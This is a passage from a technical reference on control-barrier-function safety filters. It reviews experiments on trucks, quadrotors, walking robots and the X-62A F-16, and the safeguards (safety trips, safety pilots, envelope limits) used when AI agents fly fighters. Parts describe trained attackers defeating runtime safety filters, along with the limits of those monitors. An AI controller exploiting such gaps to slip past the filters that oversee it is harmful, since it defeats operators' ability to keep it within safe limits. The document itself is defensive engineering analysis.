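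| System | Pursuer's aim | Reached goal | Caught | No safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and filter | Current position | 96.8% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Planner and filter | Predicted position | 83.0% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Filter alone | Current position | 95.8% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Filter alone | Predicted position | 67.6% | 0% | 27.2% |

The assumed bound was the same throughout, but the smarter pursuer left the robot without a safe action far more often. Obstacles also affected the results. Among L-shaped obstacles, which can trap the robot, the full system reached the goal in only 51.6% of runs against the smarter pursuer. The simulation stopped whenever the filter found no safe action, whereas an aircraft would have to keep flying, so the zero capture rate excludes anything that would have happened after that point.

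In *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations*, Sportelli, Barr and colleagues (2026) let the controller take more risk. Their spacecraft has to come within 5 m of a target while a hostile guard tries to get within 10 m of the spacecraft. The scenario came from a competition that kept the guard's strategy secret, and their controller won. The controller plans a short path at each step, balancing progress towards the target against distance from the guard.

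When no plan meets every requirement, the controller halves the weight on avoiding the guard, then cuts it to 30%, and as a last resort drops it. It also ignores the guard when the way to the target is clear. An optional CBF filter can check the result, but it uses an estimate of the guard's current acceleration instead of the worst case. The design therefore does not guarantee avoiding the guard.

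In 1,000 simulated runs, the spacecraft reached the target in 940, ran out of time in 44 and was caught in 16. Some of the timeouts happened because the spacecraft gave up progress to keep its distance. In a separate comparison with 25 runs each, the adaptive controller succeeded in 72% and a version with fixed settings in 60%, a difference of only three runs. The adaptive controller's drop from 94% in the 1,000 runs to 72% in this comparison is too large to be likely by chance, so the two sets of runs probably differed in difficulty.

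### How much caution a mission can afford

A peacetime collision filter fails if it allows any avoidable collision. A combat mission, however, may be worth some risk of losing the aircraft, particularly if no pilot is on board. In that case, a filter is too conservative if the additional missions completed by relaxing it would be worth more than the additional aircraft lost. Counting the safe states that a filter forbids is not enough to determine whether it is too conservative, because some of those states may be useless for the mission and others may determine whether it succeeds.

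A larger disturbance bound can improve mission success, since a vehicle that is caught does not reach its goal. Teshome and colleagues tested this with an existing planner that has its own barrier, against a pursuer that headed straight for the robot. In one setting the barrier did not account for the pursuer's motion, and in the other it accounted for one time step of motion at the pursuer's top speed.

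| Planning | Allowance for motion | Reached goal | Caught | No safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | None | 13.2% | 82.2% | 4.6% |
| At every step | One step | 61.0% | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| Only when the pursuer is near | None | 18.0% | 78.2% | 3.8% |
| Only when the pursuer is near | One step | 68.6% | 17.6% | 12.8% |

The allowance made the planner fail to find a safe path three to four times as often, but it prevented so many captures that success rose more than threefold. The experiment tested only two settings, so it does not show how large the allowance can get before success starts to fall. The crowd simulation by So and colleagues, described earlier, covered a range of bounds, and problems appeared at both ends of the range. Neither experiment involved aircraft or missiles, so neither gives a bound that a fighter could use.

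Some ways of accepting risk give a designer more freedom than others. In the head-on meeting between equal aircraft, cutting the required separation from 150 m to 50 m shortens the distance needed only from 2,920 m to 2,700 m. Most of that distance is needed because the opponent might turn towards the aircraft. Assuming that the opponent will fly straight shortens the distance to about 1,230 m, even with the full 150 m separation, but the guarantee no longer holds if it turns.

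A designer can weigh outcomes by their likelihood. Singletary, Ahmadi and Ames, in *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Uncertainty*, build barrier functions from risk measures, which can give extra weight to the worst outcomes without requiring safety in every possible one. This suits gusts and sensor noise, whose probabilities engineers can estimate, but an opponent who learns which manoeuvres the filter treats as unlikely has a reason to choose them.

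## Experiments on trucks, drones and walking robots

A simulation includes only the disturbances that someone programmed. Physical vehicles are subject to others, such as delayed braking, and testers can compare the size of these disturbances with the bound assumed in the filter's design. The experiments below used a truck, several quadrotors and two models of walking robot. Most did not include an adversary trying to defeat the filter.

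### A truck with slow brakes

Alan and colleagues tested their input-to-state-safe filter on a full-size truck without a trailer. The truck had to keep its distance from a lead vehicle, which sent its position, speed and acceleration by radio. A driver steered while the software controlled the speed. To make the runs comparable, the team recorded the lead vehicle making one hard stop from 16 m/s and replayed that data to the truck in every run.

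The margin h was the actual gap minus a required gap that depended on both speeds. The required gap was 21.5 m when both vehicles drove at 16 m/s and 2 m when both stood still. A negative margin therefore means the truck is too close, but not necessarily that it has hit anything.

The ordinary CBF filter kept the required gap in a simulation without disturbances but consistently failed to on the real truck. The truck slowed down later than commanded, and the difference between commanded and actual acceleration reached about 4 m/s². When the team fed this difference into the simulation, the simulated truck also failed to keep the gap.

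They then treated the difference as a disturbance of at most 4.5 m/s² and added the margin from input-to-state safety, with ε(h) = ε₀e^(λh). They tried nine settings, with three runs each, and the table shows six of these settings. The last column is the distance the filter added to the nominal controller's following distance of 25 m at 16 m/s.

| ε₀ | λ | Guaranteed lowest margin | Lowest margin measured | Added distance |
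|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.5 m | 22.1 m | 25.4 m |
| 4 | 0 | −202.5 m | 1.0 m | 4.7 m |
| 5 | 0 | −253.1 m | −0.5 m | 3.5 m |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.0 m | 0.8 m | 4.3 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.4 m | 0.4 m | 4.7 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.8 m | −1.3 m | 2.2 m |

Five of the nine settings kept the required gap. The least conservative of these lengthened the following distance by 17%, and the most conservative doubled it. Letting ε vary made the guarantee far stronger at about the same following distance, as the rows with 4.7 m show.

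However, the guarantee did not predict which settings would work. The setting with the strongest guarantee fell short of the required gap by 1.3 m. Every setting that added at least 4.3 m succeeded and every setting that added 3.5 m or less failed, so much of the protection may have come from starting the stop further back. Even the strongest guarantee allows a collision, because a margin of −3.8 m at standstill would put the truck 1.8 m into the vehicle ahead.

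A heavy truck can brake at very roughly 5 to 7 m/s² on a dry road, so the mismatch took up more than half of its control authority. The filter still worked because the mismatch shrank once the brakes responded. A sustained disturbance of the same size would have been much more dangerous. The bound came from runs with the ordinary filter, but a stricter filter brakes harder and may produce a larger mismatch.

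### A disturbance bound learned in flight

The truck's bound stayed fixed after measurement, whereas Fisac and colleagues let a quadrotor update its bound during flight. The quadrotor had to learn to follow a changing target altitude in a room without touching the floor or rising above 2.8 m. A switching filter monitored the learning controller using a value function V from the safety game. The game had only two state variables, altitude and vertical speed, so the team could solve it on a grid.

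In the first flight, the bound was fixed at 1.5 m/s² in either direction. The learning controller started with all its settings at zero, so its first action was to let the quadrotor fall. The filter commanded full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor. After about a minute, the controller roughly followed the target, and the filter intervened only during fast descents. The early interventions slowed the learning because the controller rarely observed the effects of its own commands.

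In the second flight, the quadrotor also learned the disturbance bound. Like a disturbance observer, it took the difference between measured and predicted acceleration as the disturbance at its current altitude and speed. A Gaussian process, which fits a smooth function to noisy data and estimates its uncertainty, extended these measurements to all other states. The 95% confidence interval at each state became the new bound, and the computer solved the game again in about two seconds.

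Between updates, the filter repeatedly used the latest measurements to calculate the probability that the true disturbance at the current state lay within the bound. If this probability fell below a threshold, the filter applied the safest command, even when the system was far from the edge of the safe set.

The check was necessary because the first update used only ten seconds of data and made the bound too narrow, so the computed safe set was too large. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the new bound, and the filter kept it away from the floor. Once the computer had twenty seconds of data, it found a more accurate bound, and the quadrotor resumed its task. The quadrotor later flew safely in states that the original bound had ruled out.

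For the third flight, the team used a lighter quadrotor, assumed a bound of 2 m/s² and turned off the updates. After 45 seconds they switched on a fan near the floor. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly without the check, but with it the filter detected the mismatch and kept the quadrotor out of the airflow for the rest of the flight. Near the floor, the fan's effect must have exceeded the assumed bound, because otherwise the original guarantee would have held.

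A quadrotor with ordinary propellers can accelerate downwards at no more than about 9.8 m/s², which it does by cutting its thrust. The assumed bounds were therefore about 15% and 20% of its control authority in that direction. Near the floor, the thrust available beyond what it needs to hover matters more, but the paper doesn't report it.

The check used in these flights covers only the current state. Fisac and colleagues describe a stronger version that estimates the probability that the bound holds everywhere on a surface of constant V. Existing numerical methods could handle only about 25 points on such a surface, too few for a useful estimate.

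The method also assumes that the disturbance depends only on the vehicle's state. This is reasonable for a stationary fan, but an opponent can apply a different disturbance when the vehicle returns to the same state. The check would detect the change only after it had been measured, and by then the vehicle may have no room to retreat.

### Stopping a fast drone at a boundary

Before their F-16 flights, Singletary and colleagues used similar filters to keep fast quadrotors inside a geofence. In one demonstration, a quadrotor flying at over 100 km/h stopped without crossing the boundary.

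These filters blend the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, such as stopping in a hover. The proportions depend on a margin, which is the smallest distance to the boundary in a simulation of the backup manoeuvre, provided that the simulation ends in a state the vehicle can safely maintain. Blending avoids the computationally demanding calculation of how the margin changes with each state variable.

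A drone flying at 100 km/h that can brake at 10 m/s² needs 39 m to stop. A constant disturbance of 1 m/s² towards the boundary would add about 4 m. The basic theory of these filters does not include disturbances, so the designer has to add this extra distance separately. The demonstration is therefore evidence that the filter works at high speed, but not that it withstands a particular disturbance.

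### Simulating a match before each command

Walking robots have too many state variables for a grid. In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) instead have the robot simulate a short match against an adversary while it walks. They first train a fallback policy and a disturbance policy against each other with a version of ISAACS, the training scheme described earlier. The disturbance policy can apply up to 50 N of force anywhere on the robot's torso, in any direction.

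During operation, the filter repeats these steps about 3.5 times per second:

1. It copies the robot's estimated state into a physics simulator.
2. The simulated robot briefly follows the nominal controller, then switches to the fallback policy.
3. The disturbance policy pushes the simulated robot throughout the match.
4. The fallback wins if the robot reaches a stable, lowered stance within three seconds without falling.
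5. If the fallback wins, the nominal controller stays in charge until the next decision. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over the real robot.

One match against the disturbance policy would be enough to test the fallback if that policy were the worst possible, because a fallback that beats the worst opponent also beats every other. An earlier filter calculated all the states that any disturbance could produce. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it intervened five times as often as a filter based on an exact grid solution.

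The simulation result is more reliable when the robot falls than when it stays up. A fall means the filter has found a specific sequence of permitted forces that defeats the fallback, assuming the simulator is accurate. If the robot stays up, a better adversary might still have knocked it over.

Requiring the robot to reach a stable stance makes the filter err on the side of caution. With a match of only ten time steps, the filter intervened more often but still prevented every fall in a simulated test. A version that only required the robot not to fall during the match became unsafe when matches were short, because it could miss a fall just after the match ended.

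Nguyen and colleagues argue that worst-case filters are not inherently too conservative. They compare the disturbance bound to the rated load of a lift, which must carry every load up to the limit and not just 95% of them. If a filter guards against conditions that don't matter, the designer should remove those conditions from the assumed set. Their filter records the simulated fall that prompted each intervention, so the designer can judge whether that fall was worth preventing. Removing conditions works well for wind or rough handling, but a designer cannot exclude an opponent's hard turn just because allowing for it is inconvenient.

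### Rope tugs and uneven ground

In the physical tests, a person pulled on a rope attached to the robot's torso while a gauge measured the force. Another test used uneven ground with a 15-degree slope along one edge and two foam mounds, 5 and 15 cm high. The filter had not been trained on uneven ground. The nominal controller was a simple hand-made walking program.

The table gives the results for the Spirit S40, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics. The critic filter intervened when a trained critic network predicted danger, without simulating a match. The crossing time is the average for runs without a fall.

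| | Gameplay filter | Critic filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tug runs without a fall | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Individual tugs withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Lowest peak force in a run with a fall | 52.7 N | 40.0 N | 41.4 N |
| Uneven-ground runs without a fall | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Time to cross uneven ground | 41 s | 34 s | 16 s |

With the gameplay filter, the robot fell only in runs where the force exceeded the assumed bound of 50 N. With the critic filter, the robot also fell at forces within the bound. The gameplay filter made the robot take two and a half times as long to cross the uneven ground, a major drawback for tasks in which speed matters. In the tug tests, the filter intervened in 17% of time steps.

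The team also measured how hard they could pull the S40 before it fell. In a fixed, lowered stance, it withstood at least 140 N from every tested direction, so the assumed 50 N is about a third of what it could resist in that stance. A fallback trained with random rather than adversarial forces failed above 43 N in its weakest direction, which suggests that random training missed some of the most harmful forces.

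The gameplay filter kept the Unitree Go2 from falling in eight of ten runs in which testers tugged the robot, including all five in which the force stayed within 50 N. Both falls came at more than 100 N, though the robot withstood one pull of 215 N. With the manufacturer's walking controller, the robot stayed up in seven of ten runs, so this test does not show a clear advantage for the filter. The testers also could not apply exactly the same tugs to each system.

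*MAGICS* (2024) reports a similar test on the Go2 of a different learned filter, also trained with forces of up to 50 N. The robot stayed up for 25 seconds while a person pulled it with a peak force above 120 N. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a Go2 with a learned filter jumped across a 25 cm gap, but the adversary's forces of up to 30 N acted only in simulation. The physical jumps therefore tested the filter only against modelling errors.

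### Who or what chose the disturbance

The table compares the disturbances in these experiments with the bounds that the filters assumed.

| Test | Assumed bound | Applied disturbance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, ordinary filter | None | About 4 m/s² | Brake lag |
| Truck, input-to-state-safe filter | 4.5 m/s² | About 4 m/s² in the earlier runs | Brake lag |
| Quadrotor near the fan | 2 m/s² | More than 2 m/s² near the floor | Fan placed by the testers |
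| S40, gameplay filter | 50 N | Withstood up to 70.5 N, fell at 52.7 N | Person with a rope |
| Go2, gameplay filter | 50 N | Withstood up to 215 N, fell at 104 N | Person with a rope |
| Go2, *MAGICS* | 50 N | Withstood more than 120 N | Person with a rope |

A robot that withstood 215 N may not withstand every disturbance bounded by 215 N, because the bound covers a force that can last any length of time and always acts at the worst point and moment. A tug on a rope is usually brief and acts where the rope is attached. The S40 resisted one pull of 70.5 N but fell in another run where the force never exceeded 52.7 N, so timing and direction can matter more than peak force.

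Brake lag always acts in the harmful direction during an emergency stop, but it does not adapt to exploit weaknesses. A fan does not adapt either, nor did the randomly turning drone in the robot test by So and colleagues. A person with a rope can look for a moment when the robot is off balance, but ten runs give little time to learn where it is weakest. The human opponents in the physical touchdown trials by Wu and colleagues had a stronger reason to look for weaknesses because they were trying to win.

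Nguyen and colleagues tried a more determined opponent in simulation. For each filter or controller, they trained a new attacker specifically to defeat it, then ran 1,000 matches from the same starting states. The table shows how often the robot avoided a fall:

| Attacker | Gameplay filter | Critic filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random forces | 84% | 86% |
| Trained against the critic filter | 45% | 44% |
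| Trained against the gameplay filter | 3% | 10% |

The gameplay filter withstood 53 of 56 tugs from a person but failed in 97% of matches against an attacker trained to defeat it. Some starting states may have been impossible to recover from, since even random forces caused falls in about 15% of matches. But the filter survived 45% of matches from the same states against the other trained attacker, so those states explain only part of the failures. The critic filter's 44% score against its own attacker is also misleading. The attacker trained on the gameplay filter defeated the critic filter far more often, so a good score may only reflect a weak attacker.

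Nguyen and colleagues warn against relying on their filter alone in systems where a failure would be catastrophic, because its disturbance policy may not find the worst attack.

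## Flight tests on an F-16

In September 2024, a test pilot at Edwards Air Force Base in California repeatedly tried to fly an F-16 past limits enforced by a safety filter called Guardrails, which mixes the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre. The aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out new flight controls. Singletary and colleagues published the results in March 2026. As far as they know, no controller based on barrier functions had flown on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft before.

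### Predicting a backup turn

The aircraft model in Guardrails has eight state variables: three angles, three position coordinates, the roll rate and the load factor, which is the acceleration the pilot feels in multiples of gravity (g). That is too many for solving the safety game on a grid. The filter instead calculates its margin in flight, by simulating what would happen if the backup controller took over now:

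h_I(x) = min{ min h(x_θ) for 0 ≤ θ ≤ T, h_b(x_T) }

Here x_θ is the predicted state after θ seconds of the backup manoeuvre, and h is the margin to the nearest limit. The function h_b is non-negative if the manoeuvre has brought the aircraft to a condition it can hold safely. If h_I, known as a backup-based barrier function, is non-negative, the aircraft can therefore stay within its limits for T seconds and afterwards. The simulation includes the limits on the controls, so in every state with h_I ≥ 0 the filter has a command the aircraft can carry out.

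The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction is shorter. It takes the aircraft away from a geofence, and holding altitude keeps it clear of a floor or ceiling. At speed V and bank angle φ, the turn has a radius of

R = V²/(g tan φ)

At 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, the turn radius is about 2.4 km, the load factor is 2 g and a 180-degree turn takes 37 seconds. An aircraft flying straight at a geofence would have to start turning at least 2.4 km away, plus a little more to allow for the time it takes to bank. At 75 degrees, the radius shrinks to 1.1 km, but the load factor rises to 3.9 g.

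The margin to an altitude floor also comes from the predicted path, not the current height. Suppose the aircraft is 1,000 ft above the floor in a 10-degree dive at 200 m/s, and the backup pulls out at 2 g. The aircraft loses about 200 ft in the pull-out, so the margin h_I is about 800 ft.

### Mixing the pilot's command with the backup

The filter sends the aircraft a weighted average of two commands:

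u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup

λ = exp(−β max{0, h_I})

Far from every limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies the aircraft. At h_I = 0, λ is 1 and the aircraft follows only the backup command. It then flies the path the filter just predicted, so h_I cannot become negative as long as the model is right.

The constant β determines how close the aircraft gets to a limit before the filter has a noticeable effect. Singletary and colleagues do not publish their value, so the table uses 0.005 per foot for illustration. The pilot pushes the nose down at 0.2 g, and the backup pulls up at 2 g.

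| Predicted margin above the floor | λ | Load factor the filter commands |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft | 0.01 | 0.2 g |
| 500 ft | 0.08 | 0.3 g |
| 200 ft | 0.37 | 0.9 g |
| 100 ft | 0.61 | 1.3 g |
| 0 ft | 1 | 2.0 g |

If β were four times as large, λ would still be only 0.02 at 200 ft, and the pilot would lose nearly all control within the last 200 ft.

The quadratic program described at the start of this reference instead chooses the permitted command closest to the pilot's. In the wall example, full braking is the natural backup, and h_I is then the earlier margin h = d − v²/100. At 120 m and 100 m/s, the quadratic program with α(h) = h requires at least 40 m/s² of braking. If the pilot is already braking at 45 m/s², the program leaves the command unchanged. A blended filter with β = 0.05 per metre would raise the braking to 47 m/s², although the pilot's command was safe. If the pilot were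 not braking, the blended filter would apply only 18 m/s² and make more of the correction later.

Blending therefore does not compute the smallest safe change to the pilot's command. However, like the earlier quadrotor filters, it does not need the gradient of h_I, which for eight state variables would require integrating 64 additional equations alongside the original eight. Blending also lets the designer combine limits by taking the smallest margin, even though the resulting function is not differentiable everywhere. If the pilot's command and the backup command are both within the control limits, any blend of them is too.

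### Fourteen attempts to break the limits

Guardrails completed all 14 planned test points over five flights between September 9 and 20, 2024. A human pilot gave the nominal commands throughout. The filter adjusted the roll rate and load factor but not the thrust.

In the simplest test, the filter had to keep the load factor between 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot pulled the stick hard enough to command far more than 4 g. Guardrails capped the command at the limit, without using the predicted turn or the blending rule. This was enough because in the model the load factor follows the command with a short lag and never overshoots it.

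The altitude test had a floor of 18,700 ft and a ceiling of 22,700 ft. The pilot started just below 21,000 ft, tried to climb through the ceiling and then tried to descend through the floor. The aircraft stayed within both limits. The weight λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot pitched away from the ceiling, λ quickly fell to zero and the filter stopped intervening.

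The geofence test required the filter to coordinate roll and load factor. The pilot flew straight at the boundary. After about 25 seconds, the filter's commands began to differ clearly from the pilot's, and the aircraft banked until it flew parallel to the boundary. For roughly the next 25 seconds, the pilot tried to turn back towards the boundary with aggressive roll commands. With λ close to 1, the filter passed on almost none of these commands, and the aircraft held its course along the edge of the safe set.

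The team then tested the limits in combination. In one run, the pilot approached the geofence and the floor at the same time, with the nose about five degrees down. Guardrails banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees while commanding between 1 and 3 g to keep it above the floor. The pilot ended the run by taking over from the filter.

In another run, which added load-factor limits, the filter banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to follow the geofence. The pilot flew away, rolled 75 degrees the other way and attacked the boundary again with the nose dropping. When the aircraft reached the floor, the pilot pulled up hard, and the filter allowed the pull-up but held the command to 4 g. A level turn at 4 g allows at most 75.5 degrees of bank, so the aircraft was using nearly all the turning ability the load-factor limit allowed. The last run Singletary and colleagues describe lasted ten minutes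 and included several such attacks, and the aircraft crossed neither the geofence nor the floor.

These attacks were a demanding test of the filter's logic, but they provide little evidence about how it handles disturbances, because the pilot's commands reached the aircraft only through the filter. Fourteen successes are also a small sample. If the test points had been independent trials of the same kind, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 19%.

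### Overshoots, oscillation and early intervention

The measured load factor exceeded its limits several times, by fractions of a g. The filter's command stayed within the limits, but the F-16's response is more complicated than the simple lag in the model. The truck's late braking was a similar mismatch between model and vehicle, but much larger relative to the vehicle's control authority. Singletary and colleagues suggest either leaving a margin below the limit or modelling the actuators in more detail. A margin would reduce agility somewhat. If the filter capped commands at 3.7 g to keep the measured value below 4 g, the tightest level turn would be about 9% wider.

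While the pilot was pushing against the floor, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down. As it sank, λ rose and the backup pulled it up, then λ fell as it climbed and the pilot's push took effect again. This is a milder form of the chatter seen in switching filters. A stronger backup manoeuvre would reduce the oscillation, as would a blending function that took more control from the pilot near the limit. The team decided against both because it prioritised leaving the pilot in control.

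Guardrails also became active relatively far above the floor. This conservatism came from the backup manoeuvre and the blending function, as the design included no deliberate allowance for disturbances. Singletary and colleagues propose improving both, but note that the remedy for oscillation takes control away from the pilot, which conflicts with the aim of making the filter less restrictive.

The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. The filter's model left out the equation for airspeed, and the filter did not limit speed, pitch angle or angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Limits on pitch and angle of attack might prevent such losses. This matters for a fighter because a slow aircraft has less lift for turning and less energy for escaping.

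### Wind, an AI pilot and an opponent

The guarantee behind Guardrails holds for a model without wind. There was surely some wind on the test days, and the filter handled it, but the paper gives no wind speeds, so the wind can't be compared with a disturbance bound.

In a backup turn at 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, a steady 20 m/s wind blowing towards the geofence would carry the aircraft about 380 m closer to the boundary than the model predicts before it starts to move away. This increases the required distance by 16%. The filter would detect the drift, since it repeats its prediction from the measured position, but once λ is 1 it can only continue the same turn. A robust version could subtract the largest possible drift from the predicted margin, which seems practical for wind.

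No AI agent flew with Guardrails in these tests, although the X-62A can carry one. The closest published work is the simulation by Molnar and colleagues, in which a closest-safe-command filter supervised a neural network on a detailed X-62A model. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses the hazards of Have Leash, a proposed test that would have done the same in flight. A neural network would steer the X-62A or a Learjet into formation with a crewed aircraft, while a CBF filter would prevent collisions and keep the network-controlled aircraft inside a geofence. The plan called for benign conditions, with daylight, good visibility, no other traffic nearby, and a lead aircraft flying a planned manoeuvre with limited deviations.

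No other aircraft threatened the X-62A in the Guardrails tests either. Singletary and colleagues name collision avoidance as future work, using an evasive manoeuvre as the backup and adding the distance between the two aircraft to the safety function. The filter would then have to predict the other aircraft's motion as well. It could assume that ordinary traffic will continue along its current flight path, but it would have to assume that an opponent will respond to the backup manoeuvre in the most harmful way.

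A fixed backup manoeuvre could then require a much larger starting distance than the best one. In the earlier head-on encounter between two equal aircraft, the best escape turn needed about 2,920 m to guarantee 150 m of separation. A 180-degree turn would need about 4,080 m, because the opponent can fly straight ahead for 3,930 m while the pilot turns around. That is 40% more, even with no error in the estimate of the opponent's agility. The filter could avoid much of this extra distance by simulating several turns and keeping the one with the largest margin.

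### How the X-62A protects itself from an AI pilot

AI agents had flown the X-62A for almost two years before the Guardrails tests, protected by an older and simpler safeguard. According to the aviation news site The Air Current, this system of "safety trips" dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The Test Pilot School upgraded much of the aircraft in 2022 but did not change this system. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said a trip can feel "disconcerting" because things still seem to get worse at first, but that the system protects the aircraft very well.

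Calspan, which maintains the system, reports in *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022) that the experimental controller runs alongside the F-16's own flight computer rather than replacing it. Either the aircraft or the safety pilot can disconnect the controller.

The safety trips are a switching filter as this report uses the term, and Hobbs and colleagues also classify them as one. The trips are conservative by design because they confine experiments to part of the F-16's flight envelope, which gives the safety pilot room to recover. A trip ends the AI's control, whereas Guardrails lets the pilot keep flying along the limit. One stated purpose of Guardrails' load-factor limit was to avoid setting off safety trips.

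The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 AI flights on the X-62A in December 2022, all against simulated opponents. Some agents fought at close range and others beyond visual range. With the safety trips, an unsafe agent would make the team lose a test point rather than an aircraft. An official from one of the two programmes involved said the trips were the key to testing quickly, because engineers could change an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours.

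In September 2023, an AI agent in the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, the first live engagements of this kind. The programme made 21 test flights in total, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The pilots on board could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights, which does not show whether any automatic trips occurred. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the outcomes are classified.

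The agents learned safety rules in training. In the early simulations, nothing stopped them from overloading the airframe, so the team added structural limits before the live flights. A Defense Department statement quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) lists flight-envelope protection, avoidance of the ground and other aircraft, and combat training rules among the requirements. The team trained and tested the agents for compliance "in advance of formal verification methods". Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory, wrote the software linking the agents to the aircraft. It says it implemented training rules and safety protocols in that software and monitored them before a flight with the Air Force Secretary on board in May 2024. None of these accounts explains what the software did if an agent broke a rule in flight, or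 mentions a barrier function.

#### What a worst-case filter would have allowed

The two aircraft came within 2,000 ft (610 m) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said in 2023 that even the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act. In three tenths of a second, the aircraft would have closed another 160 m, so a safety pilot offered little protection against a sudden wrong turn.

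The official accounts leave out how far the aircraft were offset sideways, which determines whether a filter that assumes a hostile opponent would have permitted the fight. If the aircraft were pointing straight at each other at 610 m, they were far inside the 2,920 m that the earlier calculation requires, and the filter would have intervened long before.

If the two aircraft were instead on parallel, opposite courses 610 m apart, one pilot could preserve that sideways distance by turning 90 degrees away. An equally fast and agile opponent could at best keep pace by turning the same way at once, so the sideways distance would never fall below 610 m, however far ahead the opponent was. On such courses, a rule requiring 150 m of sideways offset would let a worst-case filter avoid intervening in a head-on pass at all. The guarantee fails if the opponent is faster or turns more tightly than assumed,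 so the offset would need some allowance for both.

### AI flights in 2026

The X-62A has since moved on to other tasks. In February 2026, The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* reported work on software for evading missiles. The 27 interceptions in April, mentioned at the start of this reference, used a T-38 trainer as the target, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. Intercepting a target is a milder test of collision avoidance than fighting an opponent who is trying to win.

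A second April programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, was more relevant to safety filters. Kohler writes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that it tested "enhanced safety rules" to stop autonomous vehicles from breaking limits set by their users. That could describe Guardrails, a switching filter, or a set of checks on the agent's plans. The Air Force has not published the method, the limits or the results.

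The VENOM programme gives standard F-16s a kit that lets an AI agent fly them. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the modified aircraft started flying in June 2026 and that an agent took control in July. According to DARPA, the kit connects to the flight controls without changing the jet's core software.

The kit seems to have some protection of its own. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* describes simulator tests to ensure that the autonomy cannot exceed its limits or the flight envelope, whatever commands it receives. A safety filter should achieve this, but the centre does not explain how the kit does it. It is also unclear from the official announcements whether Auto GCAS stays active while an agent is flying.

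They do stress one safeguard, the pilot. An officer quoted in The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026) said these aircraft will never fly without a human who can start and stop individual algorithms.

The table summarises the safeguards that the sources describe.

| Flights | Who flew | Other aircraft | Published safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | AI | Simulated | Safety trips, safety pilot |
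| X-62A, September 2023 | AI | Crewed F-16 | Safety trips, safety pilots, safety rules in training |
| X-62A, September 2024 | Human | None | Guardrails, safety trips |
| X-62A, April 2026 | AI | T-38 target | Limits set by users, tested in the parallel programme |
| VENOM F-16, July 2026 | AI | Not stated | Envelope limits tested in a simulator, pilot's switch |

So far, the barrier-function filter with published flight results has only been used on a human pilot's commands, and the AI agents have flown with safeguards whose details are mostly unpublished. The safety trips may have interfered little with the dogfights because they protect the aircraft from the effects of its own manoeuvres, such as excessive loads. These limits do not depend on how agile the opponent is. Avoiding a collision with the opponent depended on the agents' training and the pilots.

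Uncrewed aircraft have no safety pilot on board to recover them after a trip. The Air Force expects to field more than a thousand uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights between AI-flown fighters as routine by September 2026 and combat beyond visual range as the next step.
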